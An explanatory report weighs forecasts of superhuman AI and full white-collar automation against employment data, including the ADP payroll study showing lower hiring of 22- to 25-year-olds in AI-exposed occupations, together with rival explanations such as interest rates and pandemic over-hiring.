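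The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and says such an AI could automate all white-collar work.

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Deadline | What could still be true if it came true |
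|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Jobs | May 2030 | Experienced staff still direct and check the work |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Tasks | August 2027 | Every job still includes some work for people |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI research | End of 2027 | AI companies still employ researchers |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | Most firms have not started using the AI |

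A company can reach the AI research milestone and still have good reason to keep its human researchers. It reaches the milestone when it would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers without any AI. Suppose AI alone would produce 100 units of progress a month, the people alone 60, and both together 130. The company has reached the milestone, since 100 is more than 60, but letting the people go would cut its monthly progress from 130 units to 100.

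Separately from his claim about jobs, Amodei has made claims about what AI will be able to do. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes "powerful AI" that outperforms the most capable people and can work alone for weeks. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he considers such AI likely if scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers use more computing power, hold for another year or two. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei expects AI to disrupt work more than earlier technologies did, and possibly for longer.

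Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is less worried about the near future. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that in July McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He also pointed out that no occupation in the US government's O*NET database has all its tasks handled by Claude. His forecast and Amodei's could both be right, because Amodei's deadline is almost three years later. The O*NET finding reflects what people use Claude for today, which may be less than it can do.

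### From test scores to whole jobs

The argument from test results to full job automation needs five premises:

1. AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace.
2. The improvement carries over from checkable tasks to open-ended work.
3. Agents become so reliable that nobody has to check or repair their work.
4. Agents acquire the knowledge of a particular workplace that its employees have.
5. Firms adopt the agents and reorganise their work around them.

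If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone can therefore think each premise is likely and still doubt the conclusion. Large job losses require less than full automation, because a firm can cut staff while people still do part of the work.

### Will the pace continue?

The case for the first premise rests on the record so far. METR's time horizon for software rose from about one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, and forecasters who expected slower progress have had to correct themselves. In March 2026, seven weeks after making her forecasts for the year, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that those for software engineering "already feel much too conservative", and she sharply raised her guess for the time horizon.

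METR's November figure falls within Cotra's original range of 15 to 40 hours, so the correction may have been too large, unless METR's newer, harder tasks account for the difference.

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They also expected the computing power and human labour behind AI to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI itself made up the difference.

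A steady trend also doesn't give a date unless we know how far it has to go. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to predict when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. They had used METR's time horizons to do so, but they admit that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

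### Does progress carry over to open-ended work?

Fortune (2025) quotes an Anthropic researcher who thought that existing algorithms could take over office work if developers had enough suitable data. If so, models do worse at open-ended work mainly because AI companies have not yet gathered enough examples and feedback. The Remote Labor Index gives this view some support, because the best agent's pass rate on its freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41% in about a year, even though people judge the work.

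But the right data may be hard to get. A company can let a model attempt a programming task a million times and grade every attempt automatically. If the model chooses a marketing plan, the company may have to wait a year for the result, and even then it won't know whether sales rose because of the plan or because a competitor closed.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It cites the study, co-led by Kapoor, in which expert reviewers rejected two papers written by agents. That study is good evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is growing. Showing that would take repeated tests over time, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run.

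### Can employers stop checking?

Agents can replace people without being perfect, because people also make mistakes. If a clerk gets 2% of invoices wrong and an agent gets 1% wrong, the employer should prefer the agent, as long as its errors do no more harm. Agents are also improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' unassisted success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% in seven months.

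But at 46%, a person still has to find and deal with more than half of the results. The 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's data hardly grew over the same months, so reliability on easier tasks may also improve more slowly.

McCrory's research suggests that supervision still helps a lot. According to Lichtenberg, people who know more about a subject succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. An employer who removed the expert would lose that benefit, so a success rate achieved with an expert present may overstate how often the agent would succeed alone.

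### Can an agent learn how a workplace works?

An agent could read every contract, email and meeting record in a company, which no new employee has time to do. Cotra adds that agents are cheaper and far more patient than people, so they could keep much more detailed records than human teams do. One agent could then continue another's work without having followed it from the beginning.

Much of what employees know is never written down. A payroll clerk may know that one department always reports its overtime late, and that its manager forgets to mention unpaid leave unless someone asks. METR found that contractors new to its software took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, which suggests how much time such knowledge can save.

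The agent could ask colleagues, but they would have to spend time answering. Companies already accept this when they train new employees, and an agent that kept good notes could share them with every copy of itself. Testing this premise requires checking whether the questions become rare after a few months, and none of the main benchmarks runs an agent in one workplace for that long.

### Will firms adopt agents?

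Axios describes how the change could happen almost overnight. Business leaders would see the potential savings, stop creating jobs, leave vacancies unfilled and then replace existing workers. Before approving a position, Axios already asks its own managers to explain why AI won't be doing the job. Competitors that cut costs this way can also pressure firms that would rather keep their staff.

The opposing case is that adoption usually takes much longer than invention. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took time to spread. Safety is one reason for delay, since a hospital can't test an unsupervised agent on patients as casually as a student can try a chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues also mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance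 to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

Entry-level hiring could fall long before any department runs without people, because not hiring is much easier than reorganising a firm. A manager can leave a junior position empty this month, but removing the last person from a process requires deciding who is responsible for mistakes.

### Could AI research remove the remaining gaps?

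Like the forecasters, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree about what happens next, because they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects on society more than AI's abilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose it takes three years to discover a drug and seven to test it. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3, and even instant discovery would leave seven years of testing. They ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could shorten the trials, which they don't treat as a permanent obstacle. Applied to jobs, their argument implies that automation will be delayed, but not by how long.

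The forecasters reply that AI may soon do the research that improves AI. Each improvement would speed up the next, and the resulting models could become reliable and good at open-ended work and learning on the job, even if today's models are not. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI has already made AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was historically.

The forecast uses several methods to estimate when AI will surpass human AI researchers. Extending the recent rise in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is done by AI point to late 2027, and people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027.

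These dates are fairly close together, but several of the methods rely on recent data from one company. The forecasts have also changed a lot. In spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues were right to change their forecast after such a surprise, but they haven't worked out why the model was wrong, so the new dates could also be very wrong.

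The reply also depends partly on the second premise. Choosing experiments is open-ended work, and it was one of the main weaknesses of the agents whose papers the reviewers rejected. AI research is a favourable case for automation because its experiments run on computers and often produce a number to improve. But AI still has to become good at research judgement before it can do all the research that would improve its judgement in other fields.

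Outsiders can't determine whether something will slow this process down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

If the forecasters are right, slow adoption may protect jobs less than it did with earlier technologies. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. A firm might still be introducing the agents of 2027 when much better ones go on sale. Better agents could do more of the work needed to introduce them, but a legislature would still have to change any law that requires a licensed person's signature.

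### What happens when AI does most of a job?

Suppose ten people in a legal department prepare contracts. They research the law, draft the text, check it and negotiate with the other side. A contract is worth nothing to the client until all four tasks are finished. If AI does the research and drafting in seconds, the number of contracts the department can complete depends on how long checking and negotiating take.

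This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. This may already be happening at software companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, summarises an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

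Let a be the share of the old working hours that AI takes over, and c the time people spend checking its work, also as a share of the old hours. The labour needed for each contract, compared with before, is

1 − a + c

If agents take over 80% of the hours and checking adds back 10%, each contract needs 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, or 30%, of the old labour. A department of ten people then needs only three for the same output. It needs six to complete twice as many contracts and 12 to complete four times as many. Employment falls unless output rises to at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times its old level.

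Amodei used similar reasoning in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). This estimate leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking takes 10% of the original hours, each unit of output needs 20% of the original labour, and people become only five times as productive.

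Whether output grows enough to preserve jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper legal services might likewise attract people who couldn't afford a lawyer before. But prices usually fall by less than the need for labour. If a contract costs $100, half of it for wages, cutting labour by 70% lowers the cost to $65, before paying for the AI. A 35% price cut would have to more than triple sales to keep the same number of people employed. That may happen with custom software, which many small firms would buy if they could afford it. It is less likely with tax returns, because most people need only one a year.

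Demand also takes time to grow. At 15% a year, output would take eight to nine years to reach 3.3 times its starting level. If the agents took over their 80% within two years, the department would need only four of its ten people at that point. Amodei acknowledged that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could therefore cause a big disruption.

The losses may also fall mostly on beginners. Suppose eight of the ten people are juniors who do the research and drafting, and two are senior lawyers who negotiate. If agents take over the juniors' work and checking the agents' work requires experience, the department needs three senior lawyers and no juniors. Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs could then come true while senior lawyers remained in demand. The department would eventually have trouble replacing its senior lawyers, because nobody would be learning the work.

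Growth in demand can save jobs only while some of the work still needs people. If AI did 99% of the work and nobody had to check it, a hundredfold increase in output would keep everyone employed. If AI did all of the work, each contract would need no human labour, so no increase in demand would restore the jobs.

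## What do employment data show so far?

Employment data show no mass job losses from AI, but employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI can help most. US employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Yet in June, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in other occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused.

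### What does "exposed to AI" mean?

Economists call an occupation exposed if AI could help with many of its tasks. A widely used measure, published by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, rates the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It counts as half a task if this would require extra software built around the model.

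Suppose an occupation has ten equally long tasks, of which four count in full, four count half and two don't count. Its exposure is 60%. Even if all the extra software existed, halving the time for eight tasks would save 40% of working hours, and a person would still do part of every task. A high score may therefore mean that one worker can do more. Whether the employer then needs fewer workers depends on demand.

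Exposure also doesn't measure how well AI does the tasks. Anthropic has tried to correct for this by weighting each task by its importance and by how often Claude succeeds at it. On that measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now has its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

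### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The 19% figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

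Young workers in exposed occupations made up less than 6% of the sample, so the shortfall is only about 1% of all jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%.

The shortfall in young workers comes mostly from weaker hiring rather than job losses. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, while hiring rates in the two groups have diverged. Base pay has hardly changed in response, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

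Central bank economists have found similar patterns. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study for the Cleveland Fed, reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found in October that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that use AI heavily had not changed their total employment noticeably more than other firms.

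California may be an exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks job losses using unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a related report by the group as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

### Studies that find little or nothing

The Budget Lab at Yale checks whether the mix of US occupations is changing unusually fast. Friedman, a commentator, explains that the lab calculates a dissimilarity index from a monthly government survey of households and compares its changes with those in the years when PCs and the internet spread. The index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. For example, if clerks fall from 20 to 17 of every 100 workers and nurses rise from 10 to 13, the index is 3%.

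The lab's first study covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market, its researchers wrote for the think tank Brookings. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, an update on 14 October again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a shortfall of 1% of all jobs would move the index by about one percentage point, which is easy to miss when people also change occupation for other reasons.

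The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys on chatbot use to government records of pay and hours. They compared changes among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among those that hadn't, so that general growth in pay would cancel out. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%, and they found no effect in early-career jobs either. The work itself had changed, with new tasks such as checking AI output. But agents could do far less then than they can now.

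Studies of new US graduates also seem to disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

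Both results can be right, because a would-be programmer who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers, so a problem in a few subjects may not show up.

### Could something else explain weak junior hiring?

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing makes firms more cautious about hiring. Many companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers who made the estimate say AI may be only part of the reason. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023. The best model at that time, GPT-4, had a time horizon of about three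 and a half minutes, so AI's abilities can hardly explain how the decline began.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several rival explanations. The gap barely shrinks when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, which is evidence against the explanation that technology firms hired too many people and then cut back. They also compare occupations that are similar in other ways. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen behind the least exposed fifth.

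| Held constant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

The interest rate test may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work, because it measures how occupations reacted to rate changes before 2020, mostly through industries that make goods.

Of the three factors, education matters most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates may have learned less during the pandemic. If they did, 9 points is the better estimate of the gap. But AI may be best at replacing the knowledge that universities teach, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show whether either explanation is right. With all three factors held constant, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the gap could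 be zero.

The pandemic also makes the data harder to interpret. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by 30. A return to the pre-pandemic level would explain the first 13 points of the fall, but not the other 17.

A general hiring slowdown would also hurt young people most, because they are the ones looking for a first job. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a study for the Richmond Fed, found that workers in occupations less exposed to AI account for about half of the decline in the rate at which unemployed Americans find jobs. It describes AI exposure as an important but not dominant factor.

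The size of the gap is also uncertain. In a large government survey, it was only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the survey result could be due to chance. For professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. ADP's customers in the sample tend to be large firms, so some young people may have found work at smaller ones. A review published by Brookings calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. That seems too strong for young people in white-collar services, where the two sources agree, but it is a fair warning about the cause.

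### Do people delegate work or share it?

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation, in which the user delegates a task (such as asking for a finished translation), and augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together (such as improving a draft over several rounds). In November 2025, just over half of conversations in the Claude app were augmentation, while companies that connected Claude to their own software mostly used it for automation. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had become slightly more common in both settings by February 2026.

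People had by then used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, but using it once for a task is very different from handing the task over permanently. The shares also count conversations instead of hours. If someone asks Claude nine quick questions and then has it work alone for a day, 90% of the conversations may be collaborative even though Claude did nearly all of its work unsupervised.

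In a more recent survey of about 9,700 Claude users, summarised by Enterprise DNA, roughly half said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. Regular Claude users are probably more optimistic about AI than most workers, and their jobs may be better suited to it.

Using the index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations where people delegate more have lost more young workers. An increase of one standard deviation in delegation is associated with a drop of about 10% in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, and the link is weaker for older workers. Collaboration is not linked to such a drop, and among workers in their forties it is associated with slightly higher employment.

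This is some of the best evidence that AI plays a part, because there is no obvious reason why interest rates would hurt only the occupations where people delegate to Claude. However, the tasks people delegate are often routine, and firms might also have moved such tasks abroad or handed them to ordinary software.

### Software: test scores beside hiring

Judging by the tests, programming jobs should be affected earliest, because AI agents do especially well on work that a computer can check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment has fallen substantially among young software developers and in customer support.

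The timing fits an AI explanation less well. They note that the best score on a software-repair benchmark rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, but young people's employment growth had been slowing since the start of 2023. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but interest rates and earlier over-hiring are simpler explanations for the first year of the slowdown.

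Anthropic's own staff may give a better idea of how capable agents affect hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% over roughly the same period.

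The share of juniors among new hires can fall even when a company hires as many juniors as before. If it hires 27 juniors among 100 people one year and 27 among 300 the next, the share falls from 27% to 9%. But hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical knowledge, which suggests that the work has changed.

Anthropic's employees also still have plenty to do. Even those in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and an agent in an interactive session spends 80% of its time waiting for a person to reply. Similarly, in the tests, agents produce a lot of code but maintainers would reject some of it.

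In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring. These companies chose to buy Claude, so they have probably adopted AI more than most.

### Can the data show the effect of the newest agents?

So far, the gap for young workers has not widened faster as agents have improved. It grew to 15% in the 32 months up to July 2025, or almost half a percentage point a month. It grew by another four points over the next 11 months, a slightly slower rate. The study's headline figures of 13%, 16% and then 19% give a different impression because the first two came from another method.

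However, the payroll data end in June 2026, before the best agent's pass rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose from 16% in July to 41% in November. Hiring also reacts slowly. If a firm tried one of these agents in November and decided to hire fewer graduates the following summer, payroll records would not show it until the second half of 2027.

The exposure scores are also a problem because they reflect what people thought language models could do a few years ago. An agent that can operate 3D software could do part of an animator's work, which may have looked fairly safe from a chatbot. If such occupations are in the "less exposed" group and start to lose jobs too, the gap between the groups will shrink, and AI will seem to have less effect even though it is affecting more occupations.

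Comparing firms that use agents with firms that don't would avoid this problem, but ADP's records are anonymous, so researchers can't match them to data on which firms use agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare only states. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most heavily for their size. Those states may also have more of the technology and finance firms that were cutting back anyway.
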